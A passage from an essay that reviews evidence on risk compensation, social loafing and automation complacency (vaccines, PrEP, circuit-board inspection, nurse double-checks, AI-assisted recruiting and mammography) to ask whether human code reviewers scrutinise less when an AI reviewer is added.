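For *Does vaccination elicit risk compensation?* (2023), McColl, Martin-Lapoirie and colleagues ran seven online surveys of about 2,000 people each in France between February and September 2021. They asked about wearing masks, washing hands, and avoiding physical contact and social gatherings. To reduce the bias from cautious people being more likely to get vaccinated, they compared vaccinated people with people who intended to get vaccinated but hadn't yet.

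In September, people with one dose had about half the odds of always wearing a mask in public (odds ratio 0.48). Fully vaccinated people were less likely to avoid gatherings in both July and September. McColl and colleagues concluded that compensation happened occasionally but not systematically, and probably not enough to undermine the vaccination campaign.

Even this may be too strong. The surveys allow 56 comparisons between vaccinated people and the comparison group, and about three would be statistically significant by chance. Seven were significant; five showed less caution and two showed more. By September, most people who wanted a vaccine had received one, and only 63 people remained in the comparison group. Fully vaccinated people showed no significant drop in mask wearing that month, although they had more protection than people with one dose. They could also use a health pass to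 enter restaurants and cinemas, so they had more chances to socialize whether or not they felt safer.

### PrEP and the choice of outcome

PrEP, or pre-exposure prophylaxis, is medication that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Unlike condoms, it does not protect against other sexually transmitted infections. Researchers therefore get different answers depending on whether they measure condom use, other infections or HIV infections.

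People seem to use condoms less when they take PrEP, an HIV prevention drug. *Give PrEP a chance* describes an analysis of studies in which participants knew they were taking the drug. The analysis suggested that they had more sex without condoms, though perhaps only among men who were already having some. About half of the 41 participants interviewed in a trial called PROUD said they were taking more risks.

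The evidence on other sexually transmitted infections is mixed. In the pooled trials that Mantzari and colleagues cite, syphilis was 8% more common among people offered PrEP, gonorrhoea 7% more common and chlamydia 3% less common, but no difference was statistically significant. Some studies outside trials report rising infections among PrEP users. Part of that rise may come from testing, because people on PrEP have regular checks that find infections that would otherwise go undetected.

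HIV infections fall. A systematic review found that PrEP protected every population studied, so any drop in condom use did not cancel the benefit.

These three outcomes have fairly close counterparts in AI review. Condom use corresponds to human scrutiny, HIV infections to the defects that the AI reviewer is good at finding, and other infections to the defects it tends to miss, such as a poor overall design. If developers read less closely because Copilot catches routine mistakes, they may also miss problems that Copilot would never have found. A study that counts only routine mistakes would then show an improvement without measuring the loss.

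### Why trials may miss the effect

Mantzari and colleagues note that observational studies report risk compensation more often than trials do, and regard this as a sign of bias in the observational studies. That would be a good argument for most medical questions, but some of the PrEP trials compared the drug with a placebo. If participants do not know which they are taking, both groups should feel equally protected, and any extra risk-taking should appear in both. Comparing the groups then shows whether the drug works, but very little about compensation. *Give PrEP a chance* points out that a proper test would need one group that believed it was protected and another that did not, which would be unethical.

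Self-reports cause a different problem. Millest and colleagues cite evidence that the protective behaviour people report can be up to five times what observers see. Someone who exaggerates how often they wear a mask may also exaggerate how often they wash their hands, which makes the two habits seem to go together.

Many of the experiments are also very short. Gamble and Walker measured risk-taking in a single session, which cannot show whether the effect would last. With AI reviewers, the effect might instead take time to appear, because developers may check closely at first and relax only after months in which the AI seemed to miss nothing.

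People may also respond differently to protection they have chosen. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe delivery drivers who met a safety target. Those who had chosen the target themselves also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. The paper also reports a similar pattern early in the pandemic, when people who wore masks outdoors without having to kept more distance from others. The mask result could mean only that cautious people tend to take both precautions. That explains the driver result less well, because drivers in both groups met the target. Developers who asked for an AI reviewer might therefore respond differently from those whose managers imposed it.

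### Does a reviewer meet Hedlund's conditions?

In a lecture published in 2000, Hedlund surveyed the evidence on risk compensation for people who work on preventing injuries. Vrolix sets out the four conditions under which he thought it likelier:

- People notice the safety measure.
- It affects them, for instance by making the task easier or making them feel safer.
- They have a motive to change their behaviour.
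- They are free to change it.

Developers usually notice the AI review, have other work waiting and are free to read less closely. Bjoernskau, in *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, treats motive as necessary but not sufficient for risk compensation, and says that road users adjust their attention as well as their speed. Attention is what a reviewer would most easily reduce.

The second condition is less certain. Developers who regard an AI reviewer as a source of trivial complaints will not feel much safer with it. Most respondents to the survey by Newman and colleagues had checked AI comments for validity, but a developer could do that carefully and still neglect to look for what the AI missed.

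Vrolix also describes a longer list of factors by the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik, and two of them seem relevant. Elvik expected more adaptation when a measure has a larger effect, and when people had already been adjusting their behavior to the danger it reduces. Reviewers who used to read security code slowly because nobody else would check it can become less careful, and a very good AI reviewer gives them more reason to.

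It is unclear how well any of these conditions predict behaviour. McColl and colleagues argued that vaccination in France met all four of Hedlund's conditions, yet they found little compensation. This is not quite a fair test of the conditions, because McColl and colleagues took motive and freedom to mean people's reasons for getting vaccinated and their control over when to do it. Hedlund meant the motive and freedom to behave less safely afterwards, and French rules on masks and venues restricted that freedom. Gamble and Walker's result, if it is real, contradicts the first condition, since their participants did not know that the helmet was there for safety. The conditions are a sensible guide to where to look for compensation, but they do not show that reviewers will relax, or by how much.

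### Who saves effort and who bears the harm

A reviewer who reads less carefully because an AI reviewer has been added saves effort, and mostly other people bear the harm, whereas a cyclist who rides faster because of a helmet has to pedal harder and risks their own injury. Vrolix describes the economic concept of moral hazard, in which someone has both the incentive and the ability to shift costs onto another party. Insurance is the usual example, because the insurer cannot see how carefully a customer drives. A team that cannot see how carefully its reviewers read is in a similar position.

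Both differences make relaxation more likely in code review than in cycling, so the reviews of helmets and vaccines, which mostly found no increase in risk-taking, are not very reassuring about AI reviewers. Evidence from workplaces might be more relevant, though there is less of it here. The World Economic Forum's short video *Risk Compensation* describes an experiment in which roofers worked in virtual reality, six metres above simulated ground. They took 55% more risk when they had full safety gear. However, a virtual fall could not hurt them, and they would bear the harm from a real fall, whereas reviewers do not bear the harm from the bugs they miss.

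There are also reasons to expect less relaxation. Reviewers have reputations to protect, and colleagues can trace a serious bug to whoever approved it. An AI comment can also draw reviewers' attention to code they would otherwise have skimmed. Mantzari and colleagues suggest that masks may similarly remind people to keep their distance.

The comparison with helmets and vaccines is weakest where the AI reviewer does part of the person's own job. If an AI reviewer reliably finds a certain kind of mistake, a developer who stops looking for it may lose very little and gain time for harder problems. Developers may also read less of the code without feeling any safer, which would be closer to social loafing than to risk compensation.

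## Circuit-board inspectors and recruiters with a machine partner

In classic experiments on social loafing, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others were clapping or pulling with them. The circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues tested whether people also put in less effort when their partner is a machine.

### A robot that missed five defects

Cymek and colleagues analysed the results of 42 students, 22 who worked alone and 20 who worked with a robot. Each student searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The boards had 96 defects, 24 in each of four blocks of 80 images. The software blurred every image except a small square that followed the mouse, so it could record how much of each board a person uncovered and how long they took.

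Both groups first watched an industrial robot arm called Panda move a webcam over a tray of boards. The robot group then received images with red marks around the defects that Panda had supposedly found. They had to find any defects it had missed and remove any wrong marks. The researchers had scripted these results. Panda marked every defect in the first three blocks and 19 of the 24 in the last, so participants saw 240 images with no mistakes from Panda before the five misses.

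The robot group found an average of 3.3 of those five defects (66%), while people working alone found 4.2 (85%). Both groups faced the same defects, so the gap cannot come from the robot having left only the hard ones. If anything, these five were slightly easier than average, since people working alone found about 80% of all defects.

The robot still improved the combined result. Assuming participants left its correct marks in place, each person and the robot together caught about 22.3 of the 24 defects in the last block, while people working alone averaged 19.3 per block. If the participants' scrutiny had not dropped, the total would have been 23.2. Evans's feedback parameter f was therefore about −0.23, meaning that reduced scrutiny erased almost a quarter of the expected gain.

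### Searching without seeing

Cymek and colleagues predicted that people working with the robot would search less of each board and spend less time on it, but they found no significant difference in either. Both groups uncovered roughly 90% of the image area, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. In a questionnaire afterwards, both groups said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task.

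Cymek and colleagues infer that people working with the robot thought less about what they saw, and cite two similar cases. In one experiment, people working with an automated assistant opened the information they needed to detect an error, but missed the error and could not say what the information had been. In another, most of the pilots looked at a display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong. A developer could likewise scroll through every changed file at the usual speed and take in very little.

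The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers didn't measure mental effort, and they proposed this explanation only after their prediction about time and area had failed. Their tests of time and area also leave out the last block, the only one in which the robot missed anything. Even if both groups searched for equally long, the robot group may have spent part of each search checking the red marks, which would leave less time for the rest of the board.

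The low-prevalence effect, which has little to do with teamwork, is another possible explanation. People who search for rare things tend to miss them when they appear. By the last block, the group working alone had come across dozens of defects, while the robot group had not seen a single unmarked one and may have become worse at spotting them as a result. An AI reviewer that catches most defects would make the remaining ones rare in the same way, so a developer might miss more of them even when trying just as hard.

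The main result is uncertain. Cymek and colleagues report a p-value of .029, which fits a one-sided test, meaning one that counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test of the same figures gives about .06, which just misses the usual threshold for significance. A one-sided test is defensible because they had predicted the direction, but the comparison depends on only five defects at the end of a 90-minute session. Participants also signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, a "Human–robot-collaboration study" or a "Visual-inspection study". The paper describes no random assignment, so different kinds of people may have chosen each.

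The laboratory setting could also have made the effect smaller than it would be at work, because people tend to make an effort when they know researchers are studying them. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Cymek calls the setting the main limitation and asks for tests with skilled workers in real workplaces. According to the same article, workers would lose much more motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback.

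### Would a human partner have the same effect?

People also relax when the first checker is human. In an experiment by Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, participants ran a simulated chemical plant, handling three tasks at once, including a quality check on the products. Some could see the results of a partner who had already done the check almost without error. They checked much less than people working alone and missed more faults. They did not put the saved effort into the parallel task that only they were responsible for, which slightly weakens the hope that developers will spend the time an AI reviewer saves them on harder problems.

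An older proofreading study is even closer to code review. Readers spent less time on a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already checked it, but not when the first reader was less reliable.

In later experiments, reported in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek gave people a search task much like the circuit-board task, but with a human partner and no competing tasks. Participants looked for the letter E in noisy images. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither inspector searched less than people working alone, contrary to Cymek's prediction. Pairs found 6.4 of the 9 targets in each block, compared with 3.6 for one person.

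In the other experiment, second inspectors saw marks from a supposed human partner who found every target for three blocks and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, they found 3.05 of the 9 targets, almost as many as the 3.21 that people found alone. The two experiments can't show whether a robot makes people less attentive than a human does, because the partners failed in different ways. The human partner's marks vanished, and second inspectors probably noticed, since they uncovered slightly more of each image in that block. A robot's 5 misses are harder to notice when it has marked 19 other defects. A fair test would give two groups identical marks and tell one that they came from a person and the other that they came from a machine.

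Knowing that someone else would see their marks seems to have made people more careful. In the second experiment, first inspectors spent 8.9 seconds per image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone, a difference just short of statistical significance.

Accountability also mattered in Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), where two people monitored the same automated system at the same time. When they expected feedback only on the team's result, each person found 25% fewer failures than someone working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. People who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as those working alone, and as a pair they did better than one person. Few developers get individual feedback on which bugs they missed in a review.

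### Nurses who check each other's work

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital, of which 3,563 required a double check. The nurses nearly always did one, but only 1% of the required checks were independent. In almost all the others, one nurse shared information that could influence the other. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

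Errors were less common when nurses chose to do a second check that the rules did not require. The nurses may have checked more carefully because it was their own decision, but careful nurses may also be the ones who ask for a second check.

Johanna Westbrook and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with simulated patients, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, in which 82 nurses encountered planted errors. Independent pairs caught 77.7% of the errors, compared with 66.3% for single nurses. The gain came entirely from experienced nurses. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, pairs caught 67% and single nurses 73%, a difference that could easily be chance. These newer nurses also did worse as the first of two checkers than when they checked alone. The researchers attribute this to social loafing.

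*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), which calls for an end to mandatory double-checking, cites the trial mainly as evidence of loafing, because nurses were 10% less likely to detect a planted error when working in pairs. That figure describes the nurses' scrutiny, and pairs still detected more errors overall. The case against the rule depends more on cost and on how rarely truly independent checks happen on a busy ward. Westbrook also cites a children's intensive care unit in the United States that dropped mandatory double checks and saw no increase in errors or deaths.

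*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, and none found that two people detected more errors than one. Cymek's later pairs clearly did detect more. Whether the pairs checked independently may explain some of the disagreement. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains, and pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. A developer who reads the AI's comments before looking at the code is working more like the pairs who checked together.

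### Where complacency research began

A separate line of research on this problem in pilots began with Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

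After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. The result suggests that people relax once a machine has behaved the same way for a while, so its predictability matters as well as its quality. People who worked with the robot arm had the same kind of experience, because it made no mistakes on 240 images.

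When people only had to monitor the system, they caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Cymek's work with human partners fits this finding, because effort dropped sharply when people had three tasks but not when they had one. The circuit-board experiment fits less well, because its participants had only one task and still missed more defects. But its result is uncertain, so competing work remains one of the better-supported reasons to expect a busy reviewer to relax.

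### Why a better AI might get less help

An economist would expect people to relax even if their attention never lapsed. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* makes this argument with a model of a recruiter who must accept or reject a job candidate. The recruiter can follow the AI's advice, which takes no effort, or study the application, which takes effort but always reveals the right answer.

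Suppose a recruiter gains 1 from a correct decision and loses 0.2 by studying the candidate. If the AI's advice leaves the recruiter 70% sure, following it is worth 0.7 on average and studying is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the recruiter studies. A more accurate AI might leave the recruiter 90% sure. Following the advice is then worth 0.9, so the recruiter stops studying, and the accuracy of these decisions falls from 100% to 90%. If the recruiter loses C by studying, they study only when the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. A more accurate AI puts more candidates outside that range.

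In this model, decisions are perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter studies every candidate, and when the AI is perfect, because no study is needed. Mistakes happen when the AI's quality is between these extremes. The recruiter is still better off with the better AI, because the saved effort outweighs the added mistakes. The employer may not be, because a bad hire hurts the employer more.

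This argument relies heavily on the assumption that studying always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the assumption is unrealistic, and argues that the same tension would remain if effort only made people more accurate. But how much a firm loses when people stop checking depends on how good they are at checking.

### Recruiters with good and bad AI

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the candidates' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so every decision had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was almost always right. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They earned their usual hourly rate plus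 a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

The first twelve applications were practice with feedback, and the results come from the other 32. Recruiters had to click buttons to reveal each part of an application, which gave Dell'Acqua a count of clicks as well as the time spent. Adding the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one gives these figures:

| AI | Time per application | Followed the AI | Correct decisions |
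|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 seconds | – | 72% |
| 75% accurate | 30.2 seconds | 53% | 75% |
| 85% accurate | 18.8 seconds | 74% | 74% |
| Almost always right | 18.8 seconds | 85% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, as the model predicts. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, since the 1.4-second difference is well within chance. The gap between the two AI groups therefore arose mainly because the weaker AI made people work harder. The comparison with no AI is the relevant one for a team deciding whether to add an AI reviewer, and it shows little sign of relaxation. The number of clicks did not differ significantly between any of the groups, so recruiters in every group opened about as much of each application.

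Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = .52), so it does not support this conclusion. The evidence comes from a second measure, a ten-point scale that also reflects recruiters' confidence. On that scale, recruiters with the worse AI (75% accurate) scored about 0.2 points higher (p = .05 or .06, depending on the control variables). Some of that difference may come from greater confidence in right answers rather than from more right answers.

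Retellings have made the result sound stronger. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which reports that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. In Dell'Acqua's figures, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI, though the difference was not significant.

Recruiters with the 85% AI went against its advice on about 26% of applications, although it was wrong on only about 15%. If they had followed it every time, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%, so excessive trust also doesn't explain why it helped so little. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong overruled it on about 15% of applications.

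Experienced recruiters gained about 3 percentage points with the weaker AI, while less experienced recruiters gained almost nothing. The nurse trial showed a similar split. In both cases, the extra checking may have helped only when the checker knew enough to add something.

Dell'Acqua suggests that firms may sometimes want a less accurate AI, or one designed to keep people engaged. The recruiters' results give little reason to choose the less accurate one. Recruiters who used it spent ten more seconds on each application, and were then about as accurate as the weaker AI would have been alone. An employer who cared only about accuracy would have done better with the 85% AI and no recruiters. In code review, the AI alone is less likely to outperform the pair, because a developer who finds a bug the AI missed adds to the total number found. The developer can lower that total only by dismissing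 a valid comment, whereas a recruiter can override the AI's correct advice on any application.

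## Mammograms and colonoscopies read with computer assistance

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen women for cancer. CAD software marks areas that might be cancerous, and a radiologist decides whether each one needs further investigation. An AI reviewer that comments on particular lines of code does much the same job.

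In 2002 Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, began paying more for CAD. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD for under 5% of screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008. There was still little evidence that CAD made radiologists more accurate.

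Researchers usually judge readers by sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls for more tests, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall. The radiologist makes the final decision, so a cancer that CAD marks and the radiologist dismisses counts as missed. Sensitivity with CAD therefore measures the combined result of the radiologist and CAD, and does not by itself show how carefully the radiologist looked.

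### CAD in American clinics

In 2007, Fenton, Taplin, Carney and several co-authors published a study of 43 facilities, seven of which used computer-aided detection (CAD). Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* (2007) reports a sample of 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, of whom 2,351 were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening.

Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before they had computer-aided detection (CAD) and 4.20 afterwards, a difference well within chance. Specificity, which was 90.2% before CAD according to Imaging Technology News (2007), fell afterwards, so more healthy women had to come back for tests. Sensitivity rose slightly but not significantly. MDedge's *Computer aided detection cut mammogram accuracy* attributes most of that rise to carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that has not spread into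 the surrounding tissue. Fenton and colleagues calculated an overall accuracy score of 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. This score is the chance that a radiologist rates a random mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without cancer.

The radiologists recalled more women, so they seem to have followed some of the software's false marks. If they had just stopped looking, they would have recalled fewer. The steady detection rate is harder to interpret, because the software may have pointed out some cancers while radiologists missed others that they would have found without it.

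Lehman and colleagues made a larger comparison, using 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, about four-fifths of them with CAD. Some radiologists always used CAD and some never did, but 107 read mammograms both ways, so the researchers could compare the same radiologists with and without it.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| All radiologists, sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
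| All radiologists, specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| The 107 who did both, sensitivity | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| The 107 who did both, specificity | 90.7% | 89.6% |

For radiologists as a whole, the differences are small enough to be chance. Among the 107 who worked with CAD at some sites and without it at others, sensitivity was lower with CAD by a statistically significant amount, as one would expect if CAD made people search less carefully. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis. Patients may also have differed between the sites, and the 107 read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in those as in the study's other unaided mammograms, they contained about 225 cancers, of which the radiologists missed roughly two dozen. A few more misses without CAD would have shrunk the gap considerably.

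CAD may also have failed to help because it made too many false marks. In the most optimistic case Lehman and colleagues consider, CAD finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who has to dismiss nearly every mark will probably dismiss some correct ones. Evans's feedback parameter f could then be −1, a complete loss of the expected benefit, even if radiologists searched as hard as before. Developers who get many trivial comments from an AI reviewer might lose its benefit in the same way.

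This software is now old, so its results are a poor guide to how well current AI reads mammograms. They are more useful as a record of how people used it.

### Cancers the computer did not mark

To find out whether CAD weakens a reader's own search, researchers have to look at the cancers that CAD misses. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) did this with British readers in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They started with data from an earlier trial, but CAD had missed only about 16 cancers, too few for their analysis, so they assembled a new set of mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. CAD had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, either by marking nothing or by marking the wrong place.

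Twenty readers from the earlier trial read the new set of mammograms with CAD. Alberdi and colleagues had made the set resemble the old ones so that readers would not notice that the software was performing much worse. The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, far fewer than the researchers had expected. Alberdi and colleagues then gave the same mammograms to 19 other readers without CAD, to find out whether CAD had misled the first group or the cancers were simply hard to see. The second group had significantly higher sensitivity, and the gap was widest for the cancers that CAD had failed to mark correctly.

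This is close to the comparison needed for the 100 seeded defects, between what people find among the machine's misses and what they find among the same cases unaided. The main weakness is that Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The groups differed, but probably in a direction that makes the result more convincing. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it, and radiologists were classed as the more highly qualified readers in the earlier trial.

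Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, ran a similar test with a current AI system. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with the AI. The AI missed 14 cancers in the set, and the readers' median sensitivity for those cancers fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

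The loss of 32 percentage points may not all come from a poorer search. The set also included 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked. Readers working alone wrongly recalled most of these women, but with the AI they recalled fewer, and specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Recalls therefore fell in both groups of cases, which suggests that readers with the AI wanted stronger evidence before recalling anyone. Eye-tracking found only a slight change in how they looked at the missed cancers, from 0.47 fixations per second without the AI to 0.44 with it. Everyone also did the unaided reading first, so the order could have contributed.

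*The message matters* also cites several other laboratory experiments in which people missed more cancers when CAD failed to mark them than when they had no CAD. However, an eye-tracking study described in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) found that AI made radiologists more accurate overall and helped them spend more of their attention on suspicious areas. These findings are compatible because, if people look more at the places the machine has marked, they should do better when it is right and worse when the cancer is somewhere else.

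### When there is little to find

Half of the women in Alberdi's set had cancer, as did two-thirds of those in Taib's. In the American clinics that Lehman and colleagues studied, radiologists saw about five cancers per 1,000 mammograms. This difference matters because of the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss rare targets. Someone who has found nothing in hundreds of images comes to expect nothing, and may stop searching sooner or want stronger evidence before raising an alarm.

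In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists read 758 Swedish mammograms that had already been read in ordinary screening. Half were from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. The radiologists read the mammograms as a single list, without knowing how many cancers it contained.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
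|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| List with 50% cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Same list, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The new readers caught many more of the cancers, although they had less information than the original readers, who could see biopsy histories and any symptoms the women had reported. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually realised how common cancer was in the list and unknowingly lowered their threshold for suspicion. The sharp fall in specificity fits this explanation. The readers also knew they were in a study, where recalling a healthy woman harms nobody, so the frequency of cancer may not explain the whole difference.

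With the AI, the readers moved back towards its stricter standard. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Something similar may have happened in Taib's experiment, where the readers also worked from a list with many cancers.

Because of the low-prevalence effect, an AI reviewer can reduce human scrutiny even if nobody relies on it. Suppose 1,000 code changes contain 100 defects, or one for every ten changes. The AI reviewer finds 70, and the programmers fix them before a colleague opens the code. That leaves the colleague with about one defect for every 33 changes. In the earlier example with 100 seeded defects, reviewers found 12 of the 30 that the AI had missed, but would have found 15 without the AI. The rarity of the remaining defects could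 cause that loss by itself. It could affect a colleague who has never heard of the AI reviewer, and telling people not to trust the AI wouldn't prevent it.

The strength of the effect would depend on when the defects are fixed. If the colleague starts reading before the fixes, with the AI's comments still in place, the code contains as many defects as before. But the colleague may still rarely find one that nobody has pointed out, as happened to the circuit-board inspectors who worked with a robot.

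### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

A machine can also give a wrong answer instead of giving none. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how wrong answers affect radiologists in a 2023 experiment with 27 participants, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. For each one, they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI but that the researchers had made up. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

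| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. But the table compares ratings made with correct and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how they would have rated the same mammograms alone. Some of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped them. Sánchez also points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists' answers had no consequences.

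Experience seems to have helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans that included a reading without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as normal, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both with and without AI. But each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings.

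A colleague may mislead people just as easily as an AI does. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. Accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. This is close to the fair test that the circuit-board experiments lacked, although it concerns wrong advice rather than missed defects.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can check its output quickly. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a mammogram in a moment, but checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a randomised trial with 50 physicians, those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody has tested Sánchez's explanation, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, comments on code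 also vary in how long they take to check. A developer can confirm a missing null check at a glance but could need an hour to verify a comment about how two services might interfere with each other.

Researchers have tried a few ways to reduce people's reliance on computer assistance. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared showing CAD marks immediately with showing them only after people had searched the image themselves. Showing them later reduced misses overall without adding false alarms, but when people could choose whether to see the marks, few did. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) found that telling people about CAD's drawbacks made no difference, but a stronger warning with clearer instructions reduced over-reliance. General training may not be enough. Sánchez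 describes a trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model worsened the reasoning of 44 physicians, even though all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

A large trial in real screening had a much better outcome than the laboratory studies, which make AI look dangerous. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

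Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method, an increase of 29%. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some of them might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the data rule out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers set in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.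 The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

In MASAI, screening improved even though radiologists did much less reading, partly because the AI's scores determined which mammograms got a second reading. When researchers ran the same version of the AI on Norwegian data, it gave the top score to 87% of the cancers found by screening and 45% of interval cancers. Most of the second readings that MASAI dropped were therefore of mammograms unlikely to contain cancer.

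An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and the AI gives 80 of them the top score.

| | Number of cancers | Found by two radiologists | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score (two readers with AI) | 80 | 64 | 74 |
| Lower score (one reader with AI) | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 81 |

I chose the totals to be close to MASAI's sensitivity figures.

The ten extra cancers found in the first row outnumber the three no longer found in the second, but the women counted in the second row are worse off than before.

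MASAI cannot show whether the radiologists relaxed, because it changed the number of readers and gave them the AI's marks and risk scores all at once, then measured the combined result. A radiologist may well have skimmed a mammogram with a risk score of 2. The low-prevalence effect could also have worked in both directions, since sorting by risk puts many more cancers in one group and leaves very few in the other. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues warn that this kind of sorting may shift radiologists' thresholds without their noticing.

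Even the older software could sometimes replace a second reader. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, randomly assigned 31,057 women in England to screening by two readers, by one reader with CAD, or by both methods. The two methods found cancer at nearly the same rate. This result is more favourable than those from American clinics, perhaps because readers use the software more carefully in a trial than in everyday work.

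Another option is to keep the AI's findings from the radiologists. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any case that the AI scored highly went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than two radiologists alone. The radiologists could not copy the AI, though they could still have relaxed because they knew it was there.

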